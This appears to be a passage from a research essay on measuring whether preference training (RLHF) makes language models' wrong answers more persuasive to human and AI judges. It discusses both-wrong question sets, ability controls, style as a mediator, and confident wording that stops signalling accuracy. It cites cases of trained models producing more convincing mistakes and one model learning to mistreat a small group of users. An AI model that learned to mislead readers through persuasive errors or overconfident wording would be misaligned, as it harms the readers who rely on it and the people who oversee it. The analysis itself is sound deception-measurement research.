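The both-wrong set excludes the four questions that the model used to get right, although their readers have the best case for complaint because the earlier model would have told them the truth. If training made these new mistakes unusually persuasive, the both-wrong rate would not change. Flat accuracy doesn't rule this out, because it means only that training fixed as many answers as it spoiled, and both numbers could be large. Wen and colleagues' judges saw 50 questions that only one version answered correctly, but the published false positive rates leave them out. Reporting acceptance separately for each of the four groups would solve this without new data.

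The set also consists mostly of hard questions, and it shrinks as models improve. If the trained model is right 95 per cent of the time, at most five questions in 100 can belong to the set. Researchers who want 100 such questions must start with at least 2,000, and their findings may not apply to the easier questions that most people ask.

Some statisticians object to principal stratification itself. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* reports one criticism, that nobody can observe a patient's group when choosing a treatment. Similarly, a chatbot's reader doesn't know whether their question is one that both versions get wrong. They mainly need to know how often an answer they accept will be false. If judges in the example accept every right answer, training lowers that rate from 24 in 64 (37.5 per cent) to 20 in 80 (25 per cent),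 or to 23 in 83 (28 per cent) with the more persuasive mistakes. Such a reader should prefer the trained model, even if its training also taught it to mislead.

It can also be hard to tell which group a question belongs to. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so the same model can be right on one run and wrong on the next. If a model gets each of 100 questions right half the time and is run twice with no training in between, on average 25 questions will land in each group. The questions that went from wrong to right will look as if training had fixed them.

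*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) includes 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, choosing its most likely next token at every step in both tests. When sampled 64 times per problem, the base model answered each of the 29 correctly at least once. Its individual samples were correct 23.5 per cent of the time, so many of these problems could have been grouped differently on another run.

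Researchers can avoid sorting questions on one attempt by drawing many answers from each model. Let a_q and a′_q be the rates at which judges accept the earlier and the trained model's wrong answers to question q. The quantity to estimate is

Σ w_q · (a′_q − a_q),

with the same weights w_q for both models. Making each weight proportional to the chance that both models get the question wrong reproduces the both-wrong set on average. Zhou and colleagues took a similar precaution when they compared judges' success at catching different models' mistakes. They used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts.

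### Readers who lose when the average improves

Rubin's drug raises survival from 40 to 60 per cent, but a fifth of the patients die because they took it. The 100 questions show a milder version of this. If judges accept every right answer, their errors fall from 24 to 20, because they are no longer fooled on six questions but are newly fooled on two. More changes may be hidden among the questions the model gets wrong both before and after training. Judges accept 18 of those wrong answers each time, but not necessarily on the same questions.

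Averages can also hide differences between readers. Suppose 80 of 100 readers check an answer's reasoning, and their error rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent as the model improves. The other 20 judge by how fluent the answer is, and their error rate rises from 30 to 50 per cent. The average falls from 22 to 18 per cent, although a fifth of the readers now make many more mistakes. This worry has experimental support, because a model in the experiments by Williams and colleagues learned to treat one small group of users badly and everyone else properly.

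Even when both models are tested, it is difficult to identify which readers do worse after RLHF, because a reader who has already judged one answer to a question cannot judge another afresh. Wen and colleagues never showed anyone the same question twice, so they could not observe how one reader would have responded to both versions. Researchers can still compare groups defined before the experiment, by expertise for example, but they need enough people in each group. Otherwise, a result such as the 71 per cent of judges who did worse after the model was trained with the task-specific reward is hard to interpret, because the rest may have been better readers or just luckier with their questions.

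### Better reasoning and more convincing mistakes

Principal stratification holds the question fixed, but the model's wrong answer to it can still change. Suppose the both-wrong set contains 36 questions that the model gets wrong before and after training, each because of a mistaken idea, and half of the answers before training also contain an arithmetic slip. Judges accept 70 per cent of the answers without a slip and 30 per cent of those with one, or 50 per cent overall. Training that rewards only correct answers then removes the slips but not the mistaken ideas, so judges accept 70 per cent of the new answers. The acceptance rate for the both-wrong set rises by 20 points, although the model was never rewarded for convincing anyone.

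Zhou and colleagues found this pattern among existing models. They gave problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning to 14 open models and GPT-4o, then used the same 15 models to judge the answers. One large judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The trend was similar in all three subjects and for nearly every judge. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Another model counted surface errors and found fewer in the work of stronger models.

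The drop from 68 to 17 per cent probably overstates the effect of ability. The models came from different developers and had all been through instruction tuning, which for many included preference training, so the stronger ones may also have had more training in pleasing people. The judge also belongs to the same family as the stronger model. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written them. After a statistical adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how easy each answer was to accept, every judge still favoured its own mistakes, with odds of accepting them between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high as for other models' mistakes. A judge that accepts half of other models' mistakes would therefore accept between 70 and 90 per cent of its own.

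A shared family can't be the whole explanation, though. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all spotted errors in advanced mathematics most easily when the work came from Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore caught its own errors most easily.

These judges were all models, and people might notice different things. The most relevant evidence about people is in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), where human readers and models looked for errors that researchers had planted in chains of reasoning. Both found omissions harder to detect than contradictions or invented facts, probably because an omission leaves no text to point to. If contradictions disappear sooner than overlooked cases as models become more able, people will find the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

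The wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' study show how difficult it can be to tell ability from persuasion. Judges often began by looking for code that would fail on unusual inputs, such as a line that reads past the start of a list. The trained model wrote fewer such lines, which made its wrong programs more convincing but is also better programming. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which is harder to explain as a gain in ability.

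Wrong programs also differ in how wrong they are. In two of the pairs that Wen and colleagues published, the trained model's program passed more of the official tests than the earlier model's (26.8 per cent against none, and 44.7 against 34.2). In two others it passed far fewer. These pairs are hand-picked illustrations, so the even split is not evidence of what usually happens. The differences do suggest scoring how wrong an answer is, since judges may accept more of a model's failures partly because those failures are closer to being correct.

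A coherent mistake can harm a reader as much as manipulation can. But Fallis and Lewis's account counts it as deception only if it recurs because misleading people brings some benefit. If a model reasons coherently because doing so usually produces the right answer, its convincing mistakes are a side effect of that reasoning and don't meet this definition.

### Controls for ability

Three kinds of control could help to separate the effect of ability from the effect of rewarding approval.

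| Control | What it holds fixed | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A correctness-trained model | The starting model, the prompts and the training method | A second training run and a reliable way to check answers |
| Models matched on accuracy | The share of answers that are right | Extra checkpoints, and a match that may not extend to individual questions |
| Repeated sampling from each model | The question, and both models as they are | Many more answers for people to judge |

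The correctness-trained model is the best test of what the reward did, because any habit that comes from learning to solve problems should appear in it too. There is a specific reason to expect the two rewards to differ on hard questions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that a correctness reward gives a model nothing to learn from a question that it always gets wrong. A common algorithm draws several attempts and gives each an advantage,

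(reward − average reward) / standard deviation,

which decides how strongly training reinforces it. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails and earns 0, every advantage is 0 as well.

An approval reward still ranks the model's attempts when all of them are wrong. Suppose four wrong attempts receive approval scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, so training reinforces the most convincing mistake. A preference reward therefore has the most room to teach persuasion on questions that the model can't yet answer, and many of these questions end up in the both-wrong set.

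Correctness training normally produces the more accurate model, so it doesn't hold ability fixed. This makes some results easier to interpret and others harder. If coherent mistakes were only a by-product of ability, the more accurate model should make more convincing mistakes. But in Wen and colleagues' programming task, the false positive rate rose much less under the correctness reward. If both rates had risen equally, it would have been unclear whether persuasion in one model happened to match ability in the other.

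The main drawback is that someone must know the right answers. That is feasible for mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, but much less so for advice on a career or a medical worry, where a reader may have little besides the answer's tone to judge it by.

Matching on accuracy deals with the difference in ability more directly. Researchers can save checkpoints throughout the correctness-training run and use the one that is right as often as the preference-trained model. They can also mix the answers of two models to reach the same accuracy. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for a different purpose in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, where they wanted to match a system that was right 18.98 per cent of the time. They took 92 per cent of the answers from a model they had trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and the rest from its small base model, which gave 19.00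 per cent.

The two systems had equal accuracy only when they had one attempt per problem. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 61.45 per cent of the problems at least once and the other system solved 67.50 per cent, so equal accuracy on single attempts does not mean equal ability.

Mixtures also complicate the study of deception because the weaker model supplies a disproportionate share of the mistakes. Suppose a mixture contains equal numbers of answers from a model that is right 40 per cent of the time and one that is right 60 per cent of the time. The weaker model supplies 30 of every 50 mistakes. If judges accept 40 per cent of its mistakes and 60 per cent of the stronger model's, the mixture's false positive rate is 48 per cent, below the 50 per cent midpoint. A preference-trained model with the same accuracy would therefore look somewhat worse than it should. Using a single checkpoint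 avoids this problem, although chance still limits how exact the match can be. Zhang and colleagues' base model scored between about 8.2 and 10.3 per cent across repeated runs on the same 120 problems.

Repeated sampling lets researchers compare several mistakes by each model on the same question, but it does not by itself explain why one model's mistakes are more convincing. It also takes a lot of time wherever people have to read the answers. If Wen and colleagues had drawn 64 answers from each version for all 250 reading questions, their judges would have had to read 32,000 answers, which is 1,600 hours of work at three minutes each. The whole study took about 150 hours. Judging only four wrong answers per question from each model would take at most 100 hours, and software can pick out the wrong answers wherever the right answer is known.

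The strongest design would compare the preference-trained model with a correctness-trained checkpoint of equal accuracy. It would draw several wrong answers to the same questions from both and estimate each judge's leniency separately, as in *Verification Mirage*.

### What the earlier model could have said

Sobel's definition of deception depends on what else the sender could have said. When the earlier model gives a wrong answer, it isn't obvious whether that model could have given a right one. Researchers who study reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming are debating a very similar question, whether such training adds ability or draws out what the base model already had. Their training rewards correct answers, so their results apply most directly to models trained for correctness.

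The usual measure is pass@k, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73 per cent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models did better on a single attempt, but that their base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. The paper concluded that training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on competition problems. Their trained model solved 19.8 per cent on one attempt and the base model 10.3 per cent, but after 256 attempts both had solved about 61 per cent.

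Lucky guesses could produce such a result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest school problems. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly at least once, with valid reasoning for 24 of them. That check is essential for questions with few options. Random guessing between two answers has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, so pass@k would be uninformative on Wen and colleagues' reading task.

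In other experiments, models gained new abilities through training. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that had failed every problem of one programming type, with 128 attempts at each, could solve all the test problems after training in stages. Cai and colleagues first showed their models a few worked solutions from a stronger model, for problems at or just beyond their limit, and then applied reinforcement learning. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

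Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They trained very small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew what each model had seen, and they counted an answer as right only if every step was right. On problems of up to ten operations, which pretraining had covered, reinforcement learning improved the success rate of single attempts but not the chance that at least one of 128 attempts was right. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, improved both. The length of training may also matter, since *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training can narrow a model's range and prolonged training can widen it. Most of this evidence comes from models that are far smaller than the leading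 ones and trained for less time.

The earlier model's performance also depends on how it is prompted and sampled. Zhang and colleagues' base model rose from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent when they made every answer begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. When they also let the trained model choose the next token wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4 per cent of the time, the score reached 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing two opening tokens can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart, and that different openings also change how it responds to safety-related requests. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that a sampling method favouring answers the base model already rates as likely matches reinforcement learning on several benchmarks, but Zhang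 and colleagues found no consistent gain from it on harder problems.

A researcher who tests the earlier model with one plain prompt and one attempt may therefore put many questions in the "wrong, then right" group that the earlier model could have answered with slightly better prompting. The number of attempts still needs a limit because, as Yue and colleagues point out, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. A reasonable rule would count an answer as available only if the earlier model gives it within a set number of attempts under a prompt chosen in advance. Where training has added new ability, the earlier model has no such answer, and the correctness-trained model better indicates what an equally able honest model would say.

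The same rule should not excuse a falsehood. Suppose the earlier model would have given a certain persuasive false answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the preference-trained model gives it half the time. The functional definition depends on why a misleading signal recurs. Although the earlier model could already produce this one, it now recurs 500 times as often because people, or a model of their preferences, rewarded it.

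## Whether a change in answer style counts as deception

A false answer can become more persuasive without any change in what it asserts. A model that used to write "I think the treaty dates from 1951" may, after preference training, state the same wrong date confidently under a bold heading, with three paragraphs of background. Preference training often changes the length, layout, tone and fluency of answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained one model whose average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

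Researchers who rank models usually adjust for changes in answer style, which they see as hiding differences in substance. In a study of deception, however, style may be what misleads the reader, and adjusting for it would then remove the effect being measured.

### Confounders and mediators

A confounder differs between two groups for reasons unrelated to the treatment, and also affects the outcome. If researchers happened to give the trained model harder questions, judges would make more mistakes about its answers even if training had changed nothing, so the researchers should adjust for difficulty. A mediator is a step through which the treatment affects the outcome. If training makes a model sound more confident and that confidence persuades judges, confident wording is a mediator.

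The total effect of training is its whole effect on judges' verdicts, by any route. The direct effect is what would remain if the mediator, here the wording of answers, stayed the same. Suppose judges accept 60 per cent of confidently worded wrong answers and 30 per cent of hedged ones, and training raises the share of wrong answers that are confidently worded from 40 to 90 per cent. The false positive rate then rises from 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42 per cent to 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 57 per cent, so the total effect is 15 points. The acceptance rate for each wording is unchanged, so the direct effect is zero, and an auditor who adjusted for wording would report no change.

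The direct effect helps show whether the model's arguments became more convincing. The total effect is the right figure for receiver harm, because readers get the wording along with the argument.

In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, calls length and layout confounders, but adds that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, call length an "undesirable mediator". "Mediator" is the better word because the model produces its own style, though whether the mediator is undesirable depends on the question being asked.

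Better models may also write clearer answers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) explain in *What Wins a Vote?* that adjusting rankings for layout removes a bias if layout sways people regardless of content, but removes evidence of quality if clear structure is part of a good answer. The total effect of preference training can likewise include both honest clarity and misleading polish.

### How far style moves judges

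Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) provide good early evidence, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, that confident wording hides errors from people. They used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or assertively, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. Because the instructions might also change the number of errors, the researchers checked a sample themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. Cautious answers contained fewer errors than ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, yet crowdworkers thought they contained more.

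In the same study, ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of quality at 0.68, so a reward model trained on such ratings could easily learn to favour assertiveness. The evidence that RLHF has this effect in practice is weaker. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive at a given level of quality than a Cohere model trained on preference scores by another method, but the two models differed in many other ways.

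Singhal and colleagues measured how reward models respond to answer length. They sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and found that training barely raised the reward within a band. In the run that lengthened answers from 100 to 230 tokens, gains within bands made up only 2 per cent of the total gain. That figure is shaky because the answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. The share was 15 per cent with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, and more than half on technical questions.

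They also trained a model with a reward that depended only on length. Simulated judges preferred its answers to the SFT model's 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary RLHF. The training must have changed something besides length that the judges liked, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced even longer text (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48 per cent of the time.

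In later work, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (*RATE*, 2024) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to change one attribute at a time. They found that length affected the scores of several leading reward models much less than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. Much of what researchers call length bias may come from other features that long answers share.

More recent evidence about people comes from 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare two anonymous models. Zilinskas and colleagues found that answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19 per cent higher odds of winning, after controlling for the model that wrote them and for other formatting. When they also controlled for length and language, the figure fell to 11 per cent, which would raise an even chance of winning to 52.6 per cent. The association for varied vocabulary was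 somewhat larger, at 17 per cent.

The association between bold text and winning was about 16 per cent when users voted after one question and 3 per cent when they had asked more. People may rely less on layout once they have seen more of a model, but users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations differ in other ways. Users also voted for the answer they preferred, so the votes don't measure which one they believed.

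AI judges are not an obvious remedy. *Style Outweighs Substance* compares their preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and finds no correlation.

### Two methods of adjustment

AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. A developer could raise the original score by making a model wordy. One GPT-4 model won 22.9 per cent of its comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3 per cent when told to give as much detail as possible. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with three terms:

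P(model preferred to baseline) = σ( model + length + instruction ).

The first term is the model's general advantage over the baseline. The second depends on the difference in length, with diminishing returns, and the third allows for a model that does better on some requests than on others. Setting the length term to zero estimates the direct effect, which is how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. With this adjustment, the same GPT-4 model scored between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent.

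Style control on Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to human votes:

P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ ).

Here β is a model's strength. Each z is the difference between the two answers in length or in the number of headers, bold passages or lists, and its γ is the effect of that difference on voters. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens count for more when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long than when they are 500 and 520. In its first results, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by about 28 per cent, while the other features added 2 or 3 per cent each. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh, and Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the leaderboard has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. LMArena's *Does Sentiment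 Matter Too?* extends the method to emoji and emotional tone.

Both methods assume that no hidden factor affects style and quality together. LMSYS acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning could make an answer both longer and better, in which case the adjustment removes credit the model deserves. They also assume that the data include enough answers of similar length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this. If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, its score at equal length is an extrapolation.

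Dubois and colleagues showed how wrong such an estimate can be. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The win rate was 3.7 per cent before adjustment and 25.9 per cent after, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. Limiting the size of the length term reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2 per cent.

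Neither method distinguishes the effect of style on right answers from its effect on wrong ones, and this matters more for deception. Suppose bold headings raise judges' acceptance of both by ten percentage points. If 80 of a model's 100 answers are right, judges accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones, so they make six fewer errors. If only 20 are right, the same layout leads judges to make six more errors.

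It is also unclear whether adjustment brings rankings closer to ability. AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after adjustment, but Arena's voters may themselves prefer long answers. On Compar:IA, adjusting for every measured feature moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, fell from 0.72 to 0.64, though this could be due to chance. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings together. Studies of deception could likewise report both raw and adjusted figures for the rise in false positives.

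### Whether confident wording still carries information

Reporting both figures does not settle whether a change in style misleads. One test is whether the style still helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, both before and after training, and it uses confident wording as follows.

| | Right answers in confident wording | Wrong answers in confident wording | Chance that a confident answer is right |
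|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| After training | 95% | 90% | 51% |

The last column follows from Bayes's rule. Starting from even odds, a reader who sees a confident answer from the earlier model should put the chance that it is right at 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.40), or 67 per cent. After training, the chance is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51 per cent. Readers who still go by the old pattern will put it at 67 per cent when it should be 51. This is misuse in McWhirter's sense, with the earlier model as the population. If readers accept every confident answer, the wrong answers they accept per 100 rise from 20 to 45, although the model is right as often as before.

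Averaged over right and wrong answers alike, the readers' log penalties are as follows.

| Reader | Average log penalty |
|---|---|
| Sees no answer and stays at 50% | 0.693 |
| Reads the earlier model by the old pattern | 0.607 |
| Reads the trained model by the old pattern | 0.736 |
| Reads the trained model and has learned the new pattern | 0.689 |

Readers who still rely on the old pattern are worse informed than if they had seen no answer. Those who learn the new pattern are very slightly better informed than if they had seen none, because they no longer trust the confident tone, much as Sobel's employers discount exaggerated letters of recommendation. They are still worse off than they were with the earlier model, because they have lost a useful warning. How many readers learn the new pattern depends on how often they discover that an answer was wrong.

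Some readers never learned the old pattern. Those who ignore tone put the chance that an answer is right at 50 per cent both before and after training, so the change in wording does not affect them. Those who trust a confident chatbot as they would a confident person might put the chance that a confident answer is right at 90 per cent. They already overestimated the earlier model's confident answers, and training makes this mistake more frequent because 90 per cent of wrong answers are now worded confidently, up from 40 per cent. A fair test therefore has to measure what readers infer from a style both before and after training.

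A reward can cause most of this damage without favouring falsehood. If the reward model gives the same bonus to confident wording in every answer, ideal training multiplies the odds of confident wording by the same factor for right and wrong answers. Raising confident wording from 80 to 95 per cent of right answers raises its odds from 4 to 19, a factor of 4.75. If all questions behaved alike, that factor would raise confident wording from 40 to 76 per cent of wrong answers, and a confident answer would then be right 56 per cent of the time. The rise to 90 per cent in the example requires a larger bonus for confidence when the answer is wrong. That would be better evidence of deception in Fallis and Lewis's sense, because the bonus would be greatest where the wording misleads.

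The confidence that real models state often tells readers little. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes instruction tuning and RLHF as pushing stated confidence further towards certainty. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, while probes of the same models' internal activity scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where guessing scores 0.5. The models therefore had some information about their reliability that their wording did not convey, so a more honest message was at least possible.

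Training can restore some of that information. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that rewarding justified confidence and penalising confident errors reduced those errors more than tenfold on the strictest measure. Most of the remaining wrong answers had low confidence.

The same test applies to length. Longer answers may help if they give readers more reasons they can check, but the extra length would still be overjustification if the explaining made the work worse.

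### Programs that are harder to follow

Style can also mislead by making an answer less attractive. Wen and colleagues measured how readable the wrong programs were in their programming task. They counted helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one part of a job) and calculated cyclomatic complexity (roughly the number of independent routes through a program). The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and greater complexity.

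In one pair, the earlier model put its main test in a short function called "check", so judges knew where to look for the mistake. The trained model wrote nested loops and conditions with no helper function. Judges who could not follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which the program passed. Although judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, their ten minutes left little time to work through a difficult one.

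Adjusting for readability here would be a mistake if the tangled code is what kept judges from finding the errors. It is harder to say whether the style was deceptive. Fallis and Lewis require that the benefit of misleading people explain why a style recurs, and here it probably doesn't, even though judges were worse off. The reward depended only on two easy tests, so a tangled program earned no more than a tidy one that behaved identically. The tangled style may have spread because it happened to go with passing the tests. Confident prose is a better candidate for deception when a reward model has learned that people like it.

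The readability findings cover only wrong programs, so they cannot show whether tangled code was still evidence that a program was wrong. If the trained model's correct programs were just as tangled, the judges could not have used readability to tell correct programs from wrong ones. If the correct programs were tidier, tangled code was a sign of error that the judges failed to use.

### Giving each model the other's style

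Zilinskas and colleagues call for experiments that vary presentation while keeping the content fixed. To compare a model before and after RLHF, researchers could use a crossed design. They would take wrong answers to the same questions from both models and rewrite each in the other model's style. Different groups of readers would then judge the four versions. The false positive rates might look like this.

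| | Earlier model's style | Trained model's style |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model's content | 40% | 50% |
| Trained model's content | 45% | 65% |

Training adds 25 points in total. The new style adds 10 points to the old content but 20 to the new content, perhaps because a confident tone works better with a coherent argument. Style's share of the 25 points therefore depends on the content, so researchers should publish the figures for all four combinations of style and content. They could also run the four versions through the reward model, a form of fixed-output scoring, to see whether the style that misleads people scores higher.

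The weakness of this design is the rewriting. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats a perfect rewrite, one that changes a single attribute and nothing else, as unattainable, and uses language models to approximate it. Such models also make changes nobody asked for. A request for one quality can affect another, as the title of *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) suggests.

Reber and colleagues describe a film review full of typing errors, which a reward model scored at −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to make the review begin with a consonant instead of a vowel and change nothing else, but it also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that changing the first letter raised the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites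 correctly shows that the first letter had no effect. For the same reason, readers in a crossed experiment would see only rewritten text. To produce the version in a model's own style, the rewriter would convert the text to the other style and back.

Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice removes the bias if the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score does not depend on the attribute under study. Changing an answer's confidence probably violates the first assumption. Suppose the original answer is "The passage points to B, although the narrator may be lying". A confident rewrite might be "The answer is B", and rewriting that cautiously might give "The answer is probably B". The first rewrite removes the reason for doubt, and the second cannot restore it.

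A statement of confidence is itself a claim, so changing "The answer is B" to "B is slightly more likely than not" changes an answer's content as well as its style. Researchers could ask people to list the claims and stated confidence in each version, then discard the pairs that differ. But this would leave the answers that are easiest to restyle without changing their content, which may not be the ones that mislead readers most.

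Layout is much easier to separate from content, since a simple script can remove bold and heading formatting without changing a word. Researchers could also separate the two in programs. They could divide the trained model's tangled programs into helper functions, run every test to confirm that the outputs haven't changed, and give the tidier versions to new judges with the same ten-minute limit. If those judges caught more of the errors, the difference would be due to readability, because the programs would still fail on the same inputs.
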